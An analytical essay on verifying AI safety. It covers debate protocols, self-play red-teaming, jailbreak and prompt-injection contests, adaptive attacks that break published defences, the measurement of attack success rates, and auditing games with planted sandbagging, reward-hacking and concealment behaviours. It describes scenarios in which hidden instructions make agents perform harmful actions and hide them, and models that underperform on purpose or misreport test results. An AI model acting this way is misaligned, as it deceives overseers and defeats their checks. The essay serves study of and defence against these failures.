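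When such an argument exists, the judge has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. If a calculation uses 1,024 logic gates, Alice writes down the output of each gate and Bob points to one gate. The judge reads the 10 bits that identify the gate, plus its output and two inputs, for a total of 13 bits. For a calculation with a trillion gates, the judge reads 43 bits.

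Their main theorem is that debates in which the judge reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra advice for each question length. Letting the judge choose checks at random would not extend the class. The theorem shows that the judge's reading time is not the main limit on debate, but it again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the obfuscated-arguments problem.

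### Putting a probability on each part

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the procedure on that sub-claim until the last round, when a human judges what is left. Alice earns a reward only if Bob was wrong in the direction she named.

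Suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten sub-claims is false and neither player has any idea which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one, says that his figure is too low, and sends it to the human judge, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. She can profit from an obfuscated argument only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is, and the theorem shows that Bob can find probabilities that leave her almost no such advantage. He needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more if each claim has only a few parts. The bound on his effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims, which is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

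Bob could also attack a sound argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. The protocol therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a drug counts as effective when most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, one mistake among those 50 would be enough, so ρ would be 50.

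An argument in which every part must hold is as unstable as possible, because ρ then equals the number of parts. Mathematical proofs and claims such as "all tests passed" are of this kind. When Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses on average even if she is right. This is the safer way to fail, but the protocol then cannot accept many true claims. The theorem also requires a debater that can correctly answer every sub-question in its own argument, which rules out many intuitive judgements. The stability condition was also hard to define correctly. An earlier preprint's definition made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and corrected the error.

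The guarantee is an average over questions, and it is much weaker for rare failures than it first appears. If the assumptions fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, where *d* is the number of rounds, and training gets equally close to equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. For ρ = 4 and five rounds, ρᵈ⁺¹ is 4,096. Guaranteeing an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the coding assistant's rate of false reports, requires an ε of 1 in 50,000. The assumptions may then fail on no more than about 1 question in 205 million, which is too few for anyone to verify by testing.

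*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of stable argument to obtain a guarantee for each individual question. Alice must say which of her sub-claims are true. Bob can then either win by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, or draw one sub-claim at random, with calculated probabilities, for further debate. In the drug example, a lying Alice must have misreported at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable, so a random draw picks a misreported study with probability at least 1/4. With *d* rounds, the probability of catching her is at least 1/ρᵈ.

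Five rounds with ρ = 4 would catch a lie about 1 time in 1,000, so by the reasoning behind the rule of three, about 3,000 repetitions would catch it with 95 per cent probability. That is far fewer than the number of end points in the full argument, which is about 9.5 billion if each claim has 99 parts. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgement is people's verdicts. A substantial improvement would have to use some known structure in how people judge.

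### Judges who make mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that these theorems define the correct answer as the one the human gives. Suppose instead that the judge gives a wrong answer to 1 question in 1,000, and always to the same ones. A debate that ends in a single human judgement can have a higher error rate than this, because the debaters influence which question the judge sees, and a dishonest debater who knows the judge's weaknesses will steer towards one of them. Real judges have such weaknesses. In the written responses that *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analysed, judges sided with a debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 cases.

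According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed in theory that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and proposed diverse juries as a remedy. The diversity of a jury matters more than its size. If three jurors each err independently on 10 per cent of questions, the majority errs on only 2.8 per cent, but if they all err on the same questions, the majority still errs on 10 per cent and a debater can exploit the jury as easily as a single judge. Copies of one language model would probably err on the same questions.

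Random mistakes cause a different problem when a person makes many checks. Zhang and colleagues study a setting in which a person questions a single model, accepts its claim after enough successful checks and rejects it after the first failed one. More checks make a false claim less likely to get through, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If the person has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly failing each check on a true claim, the claim passes 50 checks in a row only 36 per cent of the time.

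*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the debaters already know how the judge decides. The debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts as they answer a series of questions, without ever seeing the correct answers. The results are unfavourable to debate as a way of training models. In some cases opposing debaters cannot learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters can learn them after a constant number of mistakes.

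Judge errors also cause more mistakes here than in ordinary machine learning. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of *dk* mistakes if the judge errs *k* times. In standard online learning, where the learner sees a label after each answer, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes over the long run. These are worst cases, and real questions may be easier to learn. Still, a developer can't assume that a model trained with a judge who is right 99 per cent of the time will be right as often.

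### The promise for attackers and defenders

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar theorem for competitive training. In their system, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. A reward model gives each prompt and answer a score between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. Under the theorem, if the players reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least zero, which counts as safe.

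The theorem assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. At equilibrium the defender's average score cannot be negative, because the defender could then do better by refusing everything. If some prompt drew an answer with a negative score, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the average below zero, so the players would not be at equilibrium. At equilibrium, therefore, no prompt draws an answer with a negative score. A test that found no failures could not support this conclusion, because it covers prompts that nobody has ever tried.

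The conclusion depends on the reward model, though, so a harmful answer that this model wrongly scores as safe doesn't count as a failure. If the defender picks its words partly at random, the argument limits only its average score on a prompt, so a defender that answers some prompt well 99 times and harmfully once can still be at equilibrium. The argument also assumes that the attacker can switch to any prompt that would work. For the coding assistant, training may appear to have settled because the attacker has never generated a project with slow tests.

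Reaching an equilibrium can be hard even in a children's game such as matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability, because an opponent can exploit any other strategy. Suppose that both start with heads and take turns switching to the best reply. The mismatcher changes to tails, the matcher follows, the mismatcher goes back to heads, and the matcher follows again. Both are then showing heads, as they were at the start, and neither has become harder to beat.

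Small adjustments do not solve the problem. Let *a* be how far the matcher's probability of heads lies above one half, and *b* the same for the mismatcher. The matcher's average payoff is then 4*ab*, and the mismatcher's is −4*ab*. If both players move a small step in the direction that improves their payoff, as in gradient-based training, the new values might be:

*a*′ = *a* + 0.1*b*

*b*′ = *b* − 0.1*a*

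Squaring and adding gives *a*′² + *b*′² = 1.01(*a*² + *b*²). The players circle the equilibrium and move slightly away from it at every step, so their distance from it doubles after about 140 steps. Smaller steps slow the drift but never bring the players closer to the equilibrium.

In competitive training, the equivalent would be a defender that learns to resist one attack while forgetting how to resist an older one. Irving and colleagues hoped that debate training would be stable near equilibrium, but described how it might not be. Debaters might become honest, get out of practice at answering dishonest arguments, and then lose to the next dishonest argument. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach, although their training reduced attack success rates.

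This problem has two partial solutions. The first is to use the players' average behaviour over time. Lechner and colleagues cite classic results showing that, with suitable learning rules, this average converges to an equilibrium even if the players' current behaviour keeps changing. The matcher in the example plays heads half the time over a full cycle. However, a developer would have to deploy a random mixture of past defenders instead of the latest one to benefit from this. The second solution is to change the game. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. An honest debater therefore has no reason to change strategy when the opponent does, though training still has to find the honest strategy.

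### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how such theorems could fit into a safety case. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate to be honest and continues the training while the agent is in use. The argument's four main premises have very different kinds of support.

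| Premise | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Empirical, partly untested | Developers can measure how well it debates, but they also need assurance that training has explored enough strategies |
| Being good at the game means that the agent is mostly honest | Theorem, with empirical conditions | Prover-estimator debate gives a proof for stable arguments and correct judges, but real research questions and human judges may not qualify |
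| The agent will not become much less honest in use | Untested | Continued training is meant to ensure this, but the debate theorems do not cover an agent whose tasks change |
| The setting can tolerate some errors | Empirical | This depends on the company's other safeguards and on how much damage one error can do |

Only one of the four premises rests on a theorem, and the theorem's conditions must be established separately. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a broader objection to safety cases for AI alignment. In established safety engineering, a safety case guides decisions about hazards throughout a system's life, whereas many AI safety cases try to justify a finished system at deployment. The objection is weaker against a plan that includes training during use, but the plan still needs to specify what the company will do when the agent turns out to be dishonest.

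Because the second premise includes the word "mostly," the argument depends heavily on the fourth. Rerunning important experiments would catch some of the false results, but a single falsified safety test that went undetected could lead the company to release a dangerous model.

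## Attack campaigns by people and by programs

The theorem about competitive training assumes an attacker who can switch to any prompt that would work. Real attackers first have to find such a prompt, with limited time, skill and money. Attack campaigns show how often they succeed. The largest public campaigns are competitions that pay people to break AI models.

### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest that the security company Gray Swan AI hosted in spring 2025. The sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models, which acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an assistant with access to medical records disclose another patient's data.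 The organisers hid the models' names. An automated judge scored the submissions, and human experts heard appeals.

The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and produced over 62,000 policy violations. They elicited every target behaviour, and no model withstood all the attacks. Attackers who hid instructions in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for those who talked to the agent directly.

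More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which uses attacks from this contest, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness between models. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late in the contest, when participants had already had time to practise on other models, so its measured attack success rate may be too high.

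Gray Swan later ran a three-week contest devoted to hidden instructions, with a prize pool of $40,000. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people attacked 13 models. Each scenario began partway through an ordinary task. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controlled the text of one marketing email in the inbox. To win, the attacker had to make the assistant mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and send the user a summary that gave no sign of this. The second requirement reflects the fact that most people read only an agent's final reply, not the long record of actions behind it.

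In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored how well the reply concealed it. Participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. After removing exact duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

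A model can resist nearly every attempt and still fail in many scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 per cent of attempts, but attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest. They succeeded at least once in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These attackers knew more than most real ones would, because they saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That claim is too strong, because better attackers than these 464 people might succeed more often. The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, and it is unclear how much difference this made.

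### Successes that kept coming

For every model in the second contest, the total number of successes rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, even after nearly 20,000 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers were therefore not close to running out of new failures to find when the contest ended. If only 100 attacks had worked on a model and each could count once, attackers who had found 50 of them would have found new ones half as often as at the start, and the line would have flattened.

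These counts do not show that each model had an endless supply of different blind spots, because the organisers removed only exact copies. An attack with a few changed words counted again, and participants could reuse a successful trick in other scenarios. For example, an attacker who discovers that slow tests confuse the coding assistant can write a thousand projects with slow tests and produce a straight line from one blind spot. Several lines became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone found an effective strategy and participants applied it repeatedly.

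A straight line could also appear if attackers got better while the easy failures ran out, since the two trends could cancel out. To find out how many blind spots remain, the organisers would need to group similar attacks and plot how often a new group appears. The total number of successes mainly shows that stopping the contest earlier or later would not have changed the success rate much.

### How long an expert needs

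The number of successes in a contest depends on how many people enter and how long they keep trying. AISI also measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to comply with a wide range of harmful requests. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found one in every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

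AISI compared how long experts needed to attack two systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the older system, while experts needed over seven hours on the newer one and had to develop a new attack. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports this as a 40-fold increase.

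Time to failure is a useful measure when every system fails eventually. Both systems would fail a pass-or-fail test, although far fewer people can do seven hours of expert work than can copy a known trick. But time to failure measures only how long the first successful attack takes. If the expert publishes the new attack, the next person may need only 10 minutes again.

Another problem is that AISI gives only one time for each system. If an expert's chance of success in the next minute is the same however long the search has lasted, then for two equally secure systems, the probability that one search takes at least *r* times as long as the other is 2/(1 + *r*). For *r* = 40, this is about 5 per cent, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The size of the improvement is much less certain. On the same assumption, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true ratio runs from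 just over 1 to about 1,560. A known attack was enough for one system but not for the other, which is better evidence of progress than the figure of 40.

The improvement also did not extend to all systems or subjects. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems, and that a model's safeguards were often much easier to break outside biology. Systems whose weights anyone can download were especially hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences.

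Results from 2026 don't show whether expert search times have continued to rise. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final fix.

OpenAI's safety report on its next model, the GPT-5.6 system card, describes several rounds of testing in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to block them. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours. Unlike real attackers, its testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy and saw immediately whether a classifier had flagged an attempt. These times, and the six hours for GPT-5.5, therefore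 cannot be added to the earlier comparison, which concerned biology.

To track progress by the time it takes to break a system, testers would have to keep the type of request, the access and the level of skill the same. They would also need to run several independent searches on each system and report the ones that failed. Leaving out the failures would make a system look easier to break than it is, because only the quick searches would count.

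### Programs that attack

Much of this work can be automated. An attack program proposes a batch of prompts, tests them on the target, scores the responses and uses the scores to update its next proposals. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses this loop to describe several methods that differ mainly in how they update. One trains the attacking language model by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward. A search method keeps the best prompts and has a language model vary them. Gradient-based methods use the target's internal calculations to estimate which changes would raise the score, so they need access to its weights. A human red-teamer follows much the same loop but can also think of a completely different approach.

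The loop works best when near misses score higher than hopeless attempts. Otherwise, as in competitive training, a program attacking the coding assistant may run for a long time before earning its first reward. Giving the program partial credit whenever the assistant leaves a failed test out of its summary would point the search in a useful direction.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering its inputs and running hidden checks. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but had typically tested against a fixed list of attacks or automated attacks not designed for their defence. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against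 most of the defences.

The attack success rate against one model trained to resist prompt injection rose from 2 per cent on a static benchmark to 96 per cent. Against two defences that change the prompt, it rose from as low as 1 per cent to over 95 per cent. Attacks still succeeded 71 per cent of the time against the most resistant filter.

A static test can mislead in this way because the defence's developers already know what the attacks look like and may have trained the model on similar ones. A real attacker will try something else. Even a very large static test would not fix this, because its bound on the failure rate does not apply to the different inputs that attackers choose.

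Knowing about the defence helps the attacker, though it isn't always necessary. One of the 12 defences relied on a check that attackers were not supposed to know about. An automated search with no information about the check succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and one with full information succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

The defences may still be useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much computation that would take. A defence that lengthened an attack from a few minutes to several days would still have failed their test. They also note that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. They tested the defences on different benchmarks, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. But the results undermine the original claims of near-zero failure, and Nasr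 and colleagues conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

In the same study, Nasr and colleagues held a contest with over 500 participants and compared the results with their automated search on a selection of scenarios and defences. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A large group can do this even if each member is unlikely to succeed. If 500 people attack a scenario independently and each has a 1 per cent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent. The comparison shows that a crowd can find failures that a good program misses, but it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program.

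In more recent tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It measured the best attack it found by how many tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark the model completed under that attack. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0 per cent of tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10 per cent at first and none after OpenAI strengthened them.

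This zero comes from a static test, in which OpenAI reran the same attack after adjusting its safeguards in response to it. AISI's experts found other universal jailbreaks in every round of testing and expected further red teaming to produce more. OpenAI also says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. The automated search helped OpenAI fix one vulnerability, but even with 700,000 GPU-hours it missed some that a few experts with good access could find.

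The advantage of human attackers may not last. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers can also use adaptive attackers in competitive training.

### What an attack success rate measures

Attack success rates often have different denominators. The 2025 contest recorded 62,000 violations in 1.8 million attempts, a rate of 3.4 per cent. The published average is 12.7 per cent because the organisers divided by user sessions, and a session could apparently include several attempts. In the later contest, attackers succeeded in 3.2 per cent of attempts, or 12.8 per cent of submissions. A reader who compared the 2025 contest's 12.7 per cent with the later contest's 3.2 per cent might wrongly conclude that agents had become four times as secure.

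Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and they must measure them accurately (measurement validity).

One of their examples is a published claim that a new jailbreaking method succeeded 89 per cent of the time and an older one 31 per cent. The researchers had generated one answer to each harmful request with the older method, but 392 with the new one, from which they picked the answer that looked most like a success. If a single answer has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of 392 will be. The new method may still be better, but the comparison cannot establish that.

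Sending a model the same request many times can work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and generated 50 answers to each with Llama 2 7B, without a jailbreak. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had achieved 88 per cent on this model, although with a different judge. Many of the requests were also not really harmful. Of the ten about political activities, only one would clearly have led to a violation of OpenAI's policy if the model had complied.

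The coding assistant example shows how much the attempt budget and the scoring rule matter. Suppose a red team builds 100 projects designed to make the assistant misreport test results. On 20 of them, it falsely reports "all tests passed" in 5 per cent of runs, and on the other 80 it never does. In 3 per cent of runs on every project, it instead reports vaguely that the tests "completed", without saying whether they passed. The red team can run each project once or 50 times, and it can count vague reports as failures or ignore them. With 50 runs, an attack on a project counts as successful if any run produces a failure.

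| Scoring rule | One run per project | Fifty runs per project |
|---|---|---|
| Only false reports count | 1% | 18% |
| False and vague reports count | 4% | 82% |

The assistant is the same in all four cases. In the top row, each of the 20 vulnerable projects has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent, chance of at least one false report in 50 runs, which gives 18 per cent of all 100 projects. All four figures are correct, but the low ones are more relevant to a programmer who runs each project once, and the high ones to an attacker who can keep trying.

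The scoring rule made a similar difference in the prompt-injection contest, where an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply also met certain requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its reply met the requirements in only about half of these, so its official rate is 8.5 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reply met them in only 24 per cent of such cases, so its official rate of 0.5 per cent implies that it took the harmful action in about 2 per cent of attempts. Gemini was therefore 17 times as vulnerable as Claude by the official rule, but about eight times as vulnerable if only the action counts.

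Most studies of harmful text cannot use a program to check an action, so they rely on a judgement about what is harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Twenty-three gave no definition, and most of the rest used an existing one or left the decision to an automated evaluator.

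Wan and colleagues then applied eight common evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, which came from one attack on two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The attack's success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the evaluator and the model. With an evaluator that scored harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 per cent when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3 per cent when only scores of 5 did.

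The choice of evaluator affected which model looked weaker. One evaluator gave attack success rates of 4.4 per cent for Llama-2 and 1.9 per cent for Llama-3, while another gave 3.5 and 7.7 per cent. A human annotator found little difference, with 4.2 and 5.0 per cent. The first evaluator missed many successful attacks on Llama-3, mostly requests for misinformation. The second flagged many of Llama-3's refusals as harmful, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. The human labels came from one of the researchers, so they are not a perfect standard, but counting a refusal as a successful attack is clearly a mistake.

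High overall agreement between evaluators can hide this problem. All eight agreed on 89 per cent of the 1,040 responses, because most attacks had obviously failed. The 112 disputed responses included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator considered successful. When Wan and colleagues tested a much stronger attack, every evaluator ranked it far above the weaker one, so the choice of evaluator matters most when successes are rare.

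A short calculation shows why. Let α be the true success rate, *h* the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. The expected measured rate is

*h*α + *f*(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50 per cent and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the responses from each. But the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system, with *h* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 for the first and *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 for the second.

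Even a very good judge can be inadequate for a model that resists most attacks. If 0.5 per cent of attacks succeed, and the judge catches every success but wrongly counts 1 per cent of failed attacks, the measured rate is about 1.5 per cent. Two thirds of the apparent successes are then the judge's errors. A developer can check a few dozen successes by hand, and Nasr and colleagues checked all of theirs because automated judges are also open to attack. Checking hundreds of thousands of apparent failures for missed successes is much harder.

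### From a successful attack to a safety claim

A verified successful attack proves that a failure exists, but the same attack may not work again because the model's answers are partly random. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks from their contest. Many failed the second time on the model they had originally broken, though at least half of those against Claude and GPT models worked again. To check whether a fix worked, a developer should therefore run the original attack many times before and after the change.

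Attacks also transfer between models, mostly from robust models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had originally broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. Developers therefore have reason to worry when an attack breaks a robust model other than their own, but can take little reassurance if their model resists attacks that worked on a weak one. Attacks on robust models also transferred best in the 2025 contest, and successful attacks from the contest worked on two models that had not been part of it.

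Some weaknesses also extended across tasks. In the prompt-injection contest, 63 nearly identical versions of one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this is due to something the models share, such as how developers train them to follow instructions.

The contests are much less useful for predicting how often agents will fail in ordinary use. Suppose an agent is as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 was in the contest, and reads 10,000 outside documents a day, one of which contains an attack. If the attack is no better than an average contest attempt, it will succeed about once in 200 days. But a real attacker can test attacks in advance and send only one that has already worked. If that attack works half the time, as many did in the rerun, it will succeed about once every two days. The estimate also depends on how many documents contain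 attacks, which a contest can't measure.

A contest also cannot establish that a failure is absent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and had no success in 24 of the 37 scenarios. An even split would have given each scenario about 324 attempts. Even if these had been independent random trials, the success rate in each of the 24 scenarios could still be as high as 0.9 per cent by the rule of three, which is above the model's overall rate. The attempts were not independent, because participants reused their own tricks, and the results depended on who entered. One participant wrote all 63 versions of the template that worked in 21 scenarios.

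## Tests on models with planted failures

Nobody knows how many weaknesses the contest participants missed in the scenarios where Claude Opus 4.5 resisted their attacks. Researchers can count the misses if they plant the failures themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden failure into a model, another team searches for it, and the first team scores the answer. Over many models, the scores estimate the method's detection rate, the probability that it finds a failure that is present. Researchers often call the altered models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

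### What a detection rate is worth

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant makes ten copies of it and trains a different fault into each. For example, one copy misreports slow tests and another ignores tests in certain folders. A red team finds eight of the ten faults, then searches the original assistant and finds none.

Before the search, the developer thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the assistant had a fault of this kind. Out of 1,000 such assistants, 100 would be faulty and 900 sound. The team detects 80 per cent of the faulty ones, so it misses 20. If it never raises a false alarm, it also clears all 900 sound ones. So 20 of the 920 cleared assistants are faulty, and the clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 10 to about 2 per cent.

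Ten planted faults give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, though. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 8 out of 10 runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. If the true rate is 44 per cent, the team misses 56 faulty assistants, and the probability of a fault after a clean result is about 6 per cent. Even if the team had found all ten faults, the interval would start at 69 per cent. If it had found 80 out of 100, the interval would run from 71 to 87 per cent, and the probability of a fault after a clean result would be between 1.4 and 3.1 per cent.

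If the team also wrongly flags 30 per cent of sound assistants, an assistant it clears still has only a 3 per cent chance of having a fault. But 270 of the 350 assistants it flags are sound, so an alarm is correct only 23 per cent of the time.

### A search with many false alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game AISI ran in which players searched for models that deliberately perform below their true ability in tests. A developer who tested such a model would underestimate its dangerous abilities. The game counted false alarms as well as misses.

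A red team of three or four people built five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not. The sandbagging models performed at full strength only when the input contained a secret password, which let the red team prove that they were otherwise underperforming. One of them, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on most tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and its password was a change in the indentation of its tool descriptions. The red team also trained some of the models to have harmless oddities, such as using double negatives often, to attract suspicion.

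The blue team, also three or four people, first had 160 person-hours to read test transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations, the numbers they compute internally as they process text. It classified one model out of five correctly. It flagged Oak and all three sound models, and recommended deploying only Cedar. One of the sound models was a copy of the small model the blue team used as its trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing. The blue team gave it a 95 per cent chance of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because the rules required high figures to win, but it still suspected the wrong models.

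The best evidence in this phase came from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise deception in a model's activations. They gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, even though its transcripts looked entirely innocent. But double negatives also produced high scores, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task and measured how far the model's score rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, so the team caught it. The team also stopped suspecting one of the sound models, but it ran out of time to train Oak on hacking puzzles and no longer flagged it. The team's final score was two out of five.

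Taylor and colleagues later found that training on a single solved hacking puzzle would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The same kind of training also raised one sound model's score on a science test by 10 points, so a rise does not prove that a model was sandbagging. The training was more useful as a remedy than as a test, because it restored the performance of both sandbagging models whether or not anyone had identified them. But training Oak on other tasks did not restore its performance on hacking puzzles. The coding assistant might likewise keep its fault if the developer trained it only on honest reports from fast projects.

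In each phase, the blue team flagged one of the two sandbagging models. With a sample that small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is about 1 to 99 per cent, and Taylor and colleagues say the game can't provide a detection rate. The game does show that a competent team can be badly wrong when the people who plant a fault also plant decoys. In an easier trial game, with simpler models and no serious attempt to mislead, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models with no false alarms.

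### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

In an earlier game, Marks and colleagues (2025) had four teams search one model for a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to reward hack, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how reward is given, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can label. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fault, and others may be much harder to find.

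Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, since a team that has learned the answer cannot search again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One version flattered every user, and another subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests. A third had a fault close to the coding assistant's. When given an impossible programming problem, it wrote code that produced the expected test answers and presented this as a complete solution.

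The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods. The simpler method trained the model to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one, KTO, also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models. The investigator could always chat with the model, usually had one additional tool, and finished by making ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten guesses correct. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

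| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, from prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, from prompts by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply whose opening words are fixed, from prompts by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

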